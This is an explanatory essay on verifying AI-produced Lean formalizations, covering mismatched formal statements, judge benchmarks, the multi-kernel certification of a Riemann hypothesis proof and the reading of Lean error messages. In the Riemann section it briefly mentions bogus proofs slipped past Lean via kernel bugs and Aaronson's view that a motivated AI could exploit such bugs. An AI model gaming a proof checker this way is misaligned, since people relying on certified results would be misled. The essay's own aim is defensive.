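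The proof is good evidence against some errors in the definitions. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a list that is too long. If one definition were loose enough to cover every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and easy to prove.

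Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one, so the presence of Lean code doesn't show that the main result was proved in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some formalizations were complete. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the informal and formal versions in the release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

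Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Such a mismatch is a problem for anyone relying on the written proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, which needs only one valid proof. Avigad and colleagues see little doubt about the result, although they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

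Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. I don't think we can infer much from this about ordinary textbook sentences.

 It is a result about the worst case, and how often a program gets such sentences right is something researchers can measure.

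### What the proofs about lean-zip covered

In software verification, the formal statement is a specification of what the program should do, and it can leave things out in the same way. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the compression program whose tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, and proved it correct in Lean. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, one of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data.

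This guarantee is useful but narrow. A program that left its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't establish that files get smaller. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip did not produce, such as an archive built by an attacker.

Those tests found two bugs, both outside what the agents had proved. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, about which there were no theorems. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed trying to reserve the memory. The other was the runtime's memory error. When a program requested close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, adding 24 bytes of overhead made the total wrap around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and read far more data into them.

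Proving a new theorem about the archive reader could have prevented the first bug. The second bug was in the trusted base, and every proof about a running Lean program depends on that base being correct.

### Ways to check a statement

Researchers judge the other methods against expert reading, but experts disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three people independently grade formal statements written by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 76% to 91%. They gave the matrix statement, which is false, grades of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Lean also confirmed errors in two other statements that most of the reviewers had accepted. One was false because it left out the hypothesis a ≤ b.

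Translating the Lean statement back into prose lets people who don't know Lean compare it with the original. But prose hides Lean's conventions. Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would become "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ", which looks right to anyone who takes the natural numbers to start at 1. The matrix statement, translated back, would also read just like the original.

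A search for counterexamples catches both of these, because it uses Lean's definitions. Trying small numbers finds a = b = c = 0 at once. Isabelle has long had two such tools. Quickcheck tests random values, and Nitpick looks for small finite structures in which the statement fails. Lean's richer types make such tools harder to build. The search can also miss a false statement that has no small counterexample.

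A prover can also try to prove the negation of the statement, which works even for abstract claims that no finite example refutes. Failing to find a proof shows very little. If the prover does find one, the formal statement is false, although the error may come from the source.

Neither method can detect a true statement that is too weak, such as the olympiad problem with half the question missing. Both also miss contradictory hypotheses, which make a statement true whatever its conclusion, so a checker has to test separately whether the hypotheses imply `False`. A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign of either problem. Aristotle proved a weaker version of Problem 124 from the collection of Paul Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

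If a trusted formal version exists, Lean can check whether the new version is equivalent to it by proving that each implies the other. But any two true theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without using the other, so the method BEq also checks that each proof uses the other statement. A failed search for a proof still doesn't show that two statements differ. Zhang and colleagues tried BEq on 183 pairs of statements that their model judges had accepted as translations of the same source, and it proved only 113 pairs (62%) equivalent. If the trusted version is wrong, a correct translation will fail the test.

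*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single comparison with a set of smaller ones. Each problem comes with "shadow" theorems, which each follow from the intended theorem and together imply it. If the theorem says that A implies both B and C, the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A new formal version of the theorem passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A version that drops C fails the first test, and one that adds a conclusion fails the second.

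They compared this and other methods with the judgments of two experts on AI-written statements that compiled:

| Method | Accepted statements that were right | Right statements that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything that compiles | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority vote of three model judges | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| Equivalence with a reference version (BEq+) | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Shadow theorems | 100% | 93.0% |

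Han and colleagues also report that, overall, the model judges agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time and BEq+ 80.6%. Rejecting every statement would have produced higher agreement, about 82%, because only 17.8% of the statements were right.

Shadow theorems did far better, but whoever writes them must already know the correct formal statement. Preparing them took about ten minutes per problem, with a model writing the drafts. That is practical for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but it doesn't help with a new theorem that nobody has formalized.

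### How reliable models are as translators and judges

A model judge needs no reference version, so it is often the only practical way to check many new statements. Its accuracy depends heavily on the material. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. Only 24% of its reports were correct, but it found 91% of the errors, which is good enough for deciding what an expert should read first.

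Zhang and colleagues had better results with 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled translations by Aristotle. Model judges probably did much worse on the shadow-theorem problems because those problems are longer and usually need several supporting definitions.

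In the same study, an agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean's error messages and a search tool, produced statements that compiled for 87.2% of the sources, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors. Lean's feedback was partly responsible for these errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With Lean's feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The feedback led to many more correct statements, but also to many that compiled only because the agent had changed their meaning.

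Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the sources, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% from each. Two other AI reviewers, one of them Opus 5.5, then examined the 54 rejected statements and found real errors in four. The other rejections came from mistakes by the judge or from unclear sources. The models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so the models' true error rate could be higher.

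A judge becomes less useful as the translator improves, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct statements and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are incorrect, it rejects 270 incorrect statements and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 10 are incorrect, it rejects 9 incorrect statements and 99 correct ones, so only 8% of its rejections are justified. A pipeline that throws away every rejected statement would then lose mostly correct ones.

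Judges are also better at noticing that a statement is wrong than at finding all its errors. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, gave eight models 460 formal statements with their sources and asked them to match each phrase of the source to the Lean code. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in just 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Fixing only the errors it reported would often leave the statement wrong.

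Many sources are also ambiguous when taken out of context. One ProofNet exercise comes from a textbook that states early on that its vector spaces may be real or complex. The original formalization covered only the complex case, which *Ground False* later corrected. To test whether models detect such ambiguity, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from 85 items, leaving too little information to determine whether the formal statement was faithful. GPT-6 Astra identified the ambiguity in only 28.2% of them. In the rest, it chose one reading and gave a definite verdict.

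## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. The code contains no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

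They could follow a procedure that Buzzard had published on Xena eight days before the release. He listed four questions that people should ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it: Is the formal statement right? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Is the proof valid?

### Is the statement right?

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1,

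ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This function can be extended in exactly one way to a function that is differentiable at every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

The zeros matter because they control how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from the number expected if each integer x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime.

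Alpöge's theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. It has five clauses, in this order:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

Lean's conventions could have caused trouble in several places. Natural numbers start at 0, so the trivial zeros are written as −2(n + 1) instead of −2n. Division of natural numbers rounds down, which would make 1/2 equal to 0, but the real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats the 1/2 it is compared with as a real number too. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean's version must have one. Mathlib's value is about −0.98, which is not zero, so the exclusion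 is redundant, but including it means readers don't need to know this.

A reader also has to trust that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that built this theory in Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib has proofs that its function agrees with the series above and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties. The definition predates the proof by more than a year, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

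Maier reports a further test, in which volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an older formalization to obtain Robin's inequality. It says that the divisors of any n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ n ln ln n, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Mathematicians already knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement that was accidentally too weak would be very unlikely to imply this inequality, and someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read the inequality instead.

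### Does the code compile?

Compiling a very large project takes a lot of memory. When Buzzard checked the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out, and he declined to make any claims about the code until Anthropic lent him one with 500 GB of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since code that nobody has read could in theory delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of its release. He kept a public table of the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One volunteer compiled it in a sandbox with no network access and got an identical export, so the result didn't depend on anything the code might have downloaded or changed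 elsewhere on the machine.

### Does the code prove that statement?

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* explains that the whole claim is in two short files. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 modules. The four propositions state that every zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about a broader family of functions, which this proof does not cover.

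Any of the other modules could have changed the meaning of a word in the two short files. The community therefore wrote a separate challenge file that contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each compared the fully explicit statements in this file with the theorems that Alpöge's code proves, and both found a match.

This comparison would be worthless if someone had tampered with the copy of Mathlib on the machine, since the challenge would then use the same altered definitions. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

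### Is the proof valid?

A fake proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been harder to spot than the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The disproof invited suspicion because it contradicted what almost everyone expected. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they would have had less reason to suspect a proof that exploited a kernel bug.

All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out `sorry` and compiled evaluation. This matters because the project uses Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Trail of Bits used `native_decide` to get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepted. Some of the code also uses tactics that skip the elaborator's usual checks and leave all checking to the kernel. This is legitimate, but the Collatz disproof got its malformed type into Lean the same way, so it was important to check the proof with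 several kernels.

The exported proof is about 61.6 GB of plain data. Sutherland's table on the evening of the release showed these results:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, replaying the compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche (newest version), on the export | Accepted in about three minutes on 64 threads |
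| lean4lean, on the compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them after a rerun |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the older version's core library |

No checker in this table rejected the proof. A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that its rules don't justify. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because the proof includes a kind of inductive type that they don't support, in which a constructor takes a function that returns members of the same type. They reported this with a separate exit code. The newest con-leche supports such types and accepted the proof, and con-ron later accepted it too.

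The five reruns were needed because lean4lean reached its default limit on the number of steps during long calculations. Sutherland raised the limit, and all five modules passed. Raising the limit lets the checker run longer under the same rules, so a correct checker still couldn't accept an invalid proof.

Lean's own kernel was the slowest on the export because it uses only one thread. Accounts differ on when it finished. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (The Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) listed it on November 21 among the checkers that had accepted the export. Maier wrote that it was still running on the morning of November 22, as were the kernel stages of comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. Both accounts may be right, since several people were running the checks on different machines. The same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

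A much shorter proof soon made the delay less important. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 794 of its modules compile and that comparator accepted it after five hours with six kernels, including Lean's own. Rubinstein ran comparator without its sandbox because his computing cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short version rewrites the original argument, so it isn't an independent proof. But a trick hidden in the original 17 million lines would probably not have survived a rewrite that removed more than 99% of them.

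### Why nobody had to read the proof

In their statement, the communities certify that both the formal statement and the proof are correct, and express "full confidence" in the result. They go through Buzzard's questions one by one, with evidence for each. The organizations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the communities' statement. These organizations have an obvious interest in Lean's reputation, but anyone with about 50 GB of memory can check the proof themselves by downloading the export and running con-leche.

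Claude was involved in almost every stage. It worked on the proof with Alpöge, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and ran the checks for Sutherland and Rubinstein through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The people involved relied on the output of checkers, which others reproduced, and two of those checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, existed long before this proof. Claude's involvement would be a serious weakness if anyone had relied on its opinion of the proof instead.

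People had to read the five statements and be satisfied with the definitions behind them. The text was short, and most of it had been in Mathlib for some time. They could leave checking the roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's code to the kernels.

Another proof posted the same day shows how much harder it is to check a proof without a formal version. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo also claims to prove the generalized hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Someone now has to work out whether those problems are real and whether Masullo can fix them.

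Aaronson was willing to bet on Alpöge's proof before most of the checks had finished. He thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining bugs, but he saw no sign that this had happened here. He also noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had failed. For example, three papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which came with Lean code, were withdrawn because of a sign error. This track record is short and wouldn't reveal an undiscovered exploit, so I'd give the direct checks much more weight.

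### Certainty and understanding

The checks establish that the theorem is true but not why, which for a while nobody could explain. Maier wrote that no one, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

Some uses of the Riemann hypothesis don't require anyone to understand its proof. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. If a paper proves "if the hypothesis holds, then X", then X is now a theorem, provided the paper assumes a version of the hypothesis that the Lean code proves.

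Mathematicians also want to understand the ideas in the proof, partly so they can use them on other problems. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the argument themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow comes first because it has a readable paper. A Navier–Stokes proof comes second because its general strategy is clear but its paper needs more work. The Riemann proof comes last, though Tao sees an advantage in having a human author to ask.

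Alpöge first said that he had left out a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, said that this length surprised him more than the claim itself. The figure turned out to be a joke, and Alpöge later admitted that the real length is about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), still more than 60 times the length of Masullo's draft.

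De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. They're right that mathematicians want this from a proof. But they acknowledge that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, so a proof that people can follow may leave some doubt about whether the theorem is true. Under their definition, we would need another word for what the kernels accepted, but the definition gives no reason to doubt it.

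The Lean code can help with the explaining. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. An upper bound holds for a certain sum over prime powers, throughout long ranges that start arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sum above this bound, so there are no such zeros.
3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

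Experts understand the last two steps well, and Lean has checked them separately with the bound as an explicit assumption. All the difficulty is therefore in proving the bound, which takes very long chains of theta lifts. Theta lifts are a construction from the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions in number theory.

Rubinstein has started writing out the argument in classical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His guide had 164 pages the day after the release and 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the bound, and the bound from thirteen further hypotheses. It doesn't yet prove any of the thirteen outright, and it still refers the reader to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

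## What an error message reveals about a wrong step

Lean rejects much of what a model tries while working on a proof, and each rejection comes with an error message. The message is usually precise about what went wrong in the Lean code, but it rarely shows whether the mathematics behind the code was wrong.

### What Lean reports

Suppose the author of the theorem about even numbers forgets the line `rw [hn]`. Lean marks a position in the file and gives this message:

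```
unsolved goals
m n a b : Nat
hm : m = 2 * a
hn : n = 2 * b
⊢ 2 * a + n = 2 * a + 2 * b
```

The top line gives the kind of error. The lines below it list the available variables and hypotheses, and the remaining goal appears after the symbol ⊢. The repair is almost evident from this message, since `hn` lets us replace n with 2b.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States*, Lean by default leaves long proofs and very deeply nested expressions out of the proof state it displays. It puts a dagger after the name of any hypothesis that a script can't refer to by name, so a model that copies such a name from the message gets another error. An expression such as `?m` stands for a value that Lean has not worked out yet.

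Nearly all messages come from the stages before the kernel. The parser reports text it can't parse, the elaborator reports unknown names and mismatched types, and tactics report that they failed. A tactic block can finish and still produce a term that the kernel rejects, as *Tactics* in Lean's older manual points out, but that normally means the tactic has a bug.

An acceptance therefore depends on the kernel, and anyone can repeat the check with an independent checker. A rejection usually depends on the parser, the elaborator, the tactics, the version of the library and the time limit. An independent checker can't review it, because there is no complete proof term to export. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes the worst result of a bug in a tactic as "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof". That is reassuring about acceptances, but it also means that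 a rejection doesn't prove the step was wrong.

### Five ways to break the example

Each of these changes to the original theorem or its script produces an error. The exact wording varies between versions of Lean.

| Change | Message, shortened |
|---|---|
| Cite an invented lemma in the last line: `rw [two_mul_distrib]` | Unknown identifier `two_mul_distrib` |
| Use the wrong hypothesis: `have h : n = 2 * b := hm` | Type mismatch: `hm` has type `m = 2 * a` but is expected to have type `n = 2 * b` |
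| Remove `hn` from the theorem, along with the line that uses it | Unsolved goals: `2 * a + n = 2 * a + 2 * b` |
| Claim `m + n = 2 * (a * b)` and keep only the first two lines of the script | Unsolved goals: `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a * b)` |
| Replace the last line with `rfl` | `rfl` failed: `2 * a + 2 * b` is not definitionally equal to `2 * (a + b)` |

**The invented lemma.** The message means only that Lean can't find this name at this point in the file. The lemma the author wanted may be true and in the library, as it is here under the name `Nat.mul_add`. Lean FRO's explanation of the error lists other possible causes, such as a missing import or prefix. In a file that doesn't import Mathlib, `mul_add` without the prefix `Nat.` produces the same message as an invented name. Lean can suggest similar names, but only through a code editor, so a model that receives only the message doesn't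 get them.

In one case from *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, a model needed the fact that the convex hull of a set is the intersection of all convex sets containing it. The model cited `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which doesn't exist. Mathlib has this fact as `convexHull_eq_iInter`, which differs by one letter, so the error looks more like a misremembered name than a failure to reason. The paper, however, concludes that the model was relying on memorized patterns instead of reasoning within the formal system.

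**The wrong hypothesis.** The mismatch shows that `hm` does not prove n = 2b. It doesn't show that the equation is false, and the hypothesis `hn` proves the equation.

Slips like this are easy to miss when reading a proof. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct proofs with plausible wrong ones, some made by small edits such as swapping two hypotheses. Only edits that Lean rejected were kept. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct proof in 59.8% of all 250 pairs. A model had to pick the correct proof in both orders to be counted as right, so random guessing would score about 25%.

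If the author omits the hypothesis `hn`, the remaining goal is the same as in the message at the start of this section, but `hn` is missing from the list above it. One more line would finish the proof with `hn`, but without it the goal is false for n = 1 and a = b = 0, so it can't be proved. The author can't tell these two cases apart from the goal alone.

The remaining goal, 2a + 2b = 2ab, is false, since it becomes 2 = 0 when a = 1 and b = 0. Lean doesn't supply this counterexample, so someone has to find it.

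Here the counterexample also refutes the original claim. Rewriting with an equation is reversible, so the remaining goal is true exactly when the original goal is. With m = 2 and n = 0, both hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Other tactics can turn a true goal into a false one, as `generalize` did with 2 + 3 = 5. When that happens, a counterexample to the remaining goal shows only that the step was bad.

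The tactic `rfl` was too weak to prove the equation, but the equation is true, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, proves it. The error message is accurate because the two sides are equal but not definitionally equal. `rfl` would also fail on the false equation 2a + 2b = 2ab, with a message of the same form.

### What it takes to show that a step is false

An acceptance shows that the statement is proved. A rejection shows only that this attempt failed. To show that a step is false, someone needs a proof of its negation, and a counterexample is often the easiest way to get one:

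```lean
theorem claim_is_false :
    ¬ ∀ m n a b : Nat,
      m = 2 * a → n = 2 * b → m + n = 2 * (a * b) :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2 0 1 0 rfl rfl) (by decide)
```

Here `h` is the assumption that the claim holds for all numbers. Applying it to m = 2, n = 0, a = 1 and b = 0 gives 2 + 0 = 2(1 · 0), which `decide` refutes by calculation. The refutation is a theorem that the kernel checks.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates claims it has refuted from claims it has only failed to prove. A language model proposes formulas that would guarantee, for example, that a controlled machine never enters an unsafe state. The system labels a formula "verified" if it establishes every required condition, "rejected" if it finds a violation, and "unresolved" if it runs out of time. In one example, two proofs of a true inequality failed in Lean because of a missing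 lemma name and a mismatched argument, and the third passed.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence against a claim when the model rarely proves true claims of similar difficulty. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis with expert-reviewed formal statements. GPT-5.5 did best, but only 6.5% of its individual attempts at undergraduate-level theorems succeeded. Lean rejected the other 93.5%, even though the theorems were presumably true.

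Suppose a claim of this difficulty is equally likely to be true or false. False claims always fail, so after one failed attempt the probability that the claim is true is

(0.5 × 0.935) / (0.5 × 0.935 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 48%.

The failure gives us almost no information about whether the claim is true. If the model could prove 99% of true claims of this kind, as it might for simple arithmetic, the same calculation would give 1%. As models get better at proving things, their failures become better evidence that a claim is false. Repeated failures add evidence too, but less than the formula implies if the model keeps making the same mistake.

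Lean sometimes rejects a proof that is essentially right. For example, adding `rfl` as a fourth line to the original script causes an error because the third line has already closed the goal. Lean correctly rejects the file as written, but anyone who concludes from the error that the argument is wrong is making a false rejection.

### Why the mistake may be somewhere else

An error message gives the position where Lean could not continue, which may be some distance from the mistake. In the Lean community's chat, a user asked about a one-line script, `apply Or.inr`, for proving "p or q or r" from r. The line reduced the goal to "q or r", and Lean reported an error at the word `by`, which comes before the script. Jovan Gerbscheid explained that the tactic had succeeded. The error came from a check at the end of the script that no goals remain.

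A bad choice can also go unnoticed for several lines. Suppose the goal is to find a number x with 3 < x and x < 5, and the author chooses 5. Lean accepts the choice, then accepts a proof of 3 < 5, and reports an error only when the author tries to prove 5 < 5. That goal is false, but the theorem is true, and the author can fix the proof by changing 5 to 4 in the line where x was chosen.

Some commands don't report failure. According to Rocq's manual, the `auto` tactic succeeds even if it leaves the goal unchanged. Lean's `try` succeeds even if the tactic inside it fails. The error then appears at a later line that depends on the progress the tactic didn't make.

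Mistakes in the theorem statement can be even harder to trace. Suppose the running example has `hn : n = 2 * c` instead of `hn : n = 2 * b`. By default, Lean treats the unknown `c` as another arbitrary number and doesn't report an error, although many projects turn this feature off. With it on, the script ends with the goal 2a + 2c = 2a + 2b, and the error message points to the proof even though the typo is in the statement.

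The number of error messages is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language*, each tactic runs on the goals that the previous one left, and a failure normally stops the later tactics from running. If the first two lines of a script are both wrong, Lean reports no error for the second until someone fixes the first.

In other places Lean recovers and continues, so one mistake can cause many errors. If Lean can't process a lemma's statement, it never adds the lemma to the environment, and every later line that cites the lemma fails with "unknown identifier". It is usually best to fix the earliest error and run Lean again before looking at the rest.

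### Splitting a proof into smaller claims

An author can make errors easier to locate by stating the intermediate claims of a proof separately. In Lean, the tactic `have` states such a claim, with `sorry` in place of any missing proof:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  have h1 : m + n = 2 * a + 2 * b := by
    rw [hm, hn]
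  have h2 : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
    sorry
  exact h1.trans h2
```

This file compiles with a warning about `sorry` and no errors, so `h1` holds, the theorem follows from `h1` and `h2`, and only `h2` remains to be proved. If the proof of `h1` had failed, Lean would have reported the error inside that block and checked the rest of the proof as if `h1` had been proved, so a mistake in one claim doesn't hide mistakes in the others.

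An outline that compiles shows that its claims imply the conclusion, but the claims may still be false. Suppose a model had instead planned to go through 2ab, with m + n = 2ab as `h1` and 2ab = 2(a + b) as `h2`. With `sorry` in place of both proofs, this outline compiles too, yet both claims are false for a = 1 and b = 0. Each is a short statement that the author can test separately, by looking for a counterexample or trying to prove its negation.

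Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a Lean prover around this idea. The prover splits a hard task into subgoals and works on them separately. There is also some evidence that successful proofs tend to have this structure. *MathAdv* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts. Many of the failures started from a reasonable idea but then lacked a necessary step, used an unsuitable tactic or cited a nonexistent lemma. The successful proofs either used the right result from Mathlib or built up the argument step by step. This doesn't prove that stating intermediate claims causes success, since easier theorems may also be easier to split up.

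### Which errors models make

The largest of these counts comes from Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*. They gave 14 models 50 competition problems from miniF2F and 50 problems from miniCTX, which tests whether a model can use definitions and lemmas introduced earlier in a file. They then sorted 56,443 failures by type:

| Type of failure | All | miniF2F | miniCTX |
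|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic failed, for example a rewrite that found no match | 14.4% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Text that Lean can't parse | 14.2% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| Unsolved goals | 13.3% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| No usable proof (`sorry`, an empty reply or a failed request) | 12.8% | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| Type mismatch | 10.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Unknown name | 7.7% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Other elaboration errors | 6.7% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
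| More tactics after the last goal was closed | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| An arithmetic tactic could not prove the goal | 4.6% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Time limit | 4.5% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Other | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The table has no row for mathematical mistakes because Lean has no error message for them. About 46% of the failures are unparseable text, missing proofs, unknown names, superfluous tactics or timeouts, none of which indicates wrong mathematics. The rest may or may not come from wrong mathematics. For example, `rfl` can fail on a true equation as well as a false one, and both would count as a failed tactic.

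The categories also don't separate outdated code from invented code. Lean 3 scripts were wrapped in `begin` and `end`, which Lean 4 can't parse, so a correct Lean 3 proof counts as a syntax error. A lemma that Mathlib has since renamed counts as an unknown name, just like one that never existed. An import statement also counts as a syntax error, because the models were told not to include one.

Models fail in different ways. Superfluous tactics accounted for 19% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures but only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Opus more often gave up and marked the proof as incomplete with `sorry`, which gives the user more information than a proof that only looks finished. The totals give more weight to weak models and hard problems, because a model that fails 32 times on one problem adds 32 failures to the count.

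The errors in failed proofs depend at least as much on the material as on the model. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 theorems from 23 software verification projects that define most of their own terms. About half of Gemini 3 Pro's failed proofs had an unknown identifier as their first error, compared with under 8% of all failures in Klingner and colleagues' count. But Xin and colleagues classified each proof only by its first error, so an unknown identifier may have hidden later mistakes.

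Some studies try to classify errors by cause, not just by message. *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (2025) lists 337 errors from proofs by Claude 3.5, including 151 type mismatches, 92 unknown identifiers and only 3 errors of proof strategy. Another language model assigned these labels from Lean's messages and the surrounding code, so they mostly repeat Lean's categories. The low count of strategy errors therefore doesn't show that the strategies were nearly always sound.

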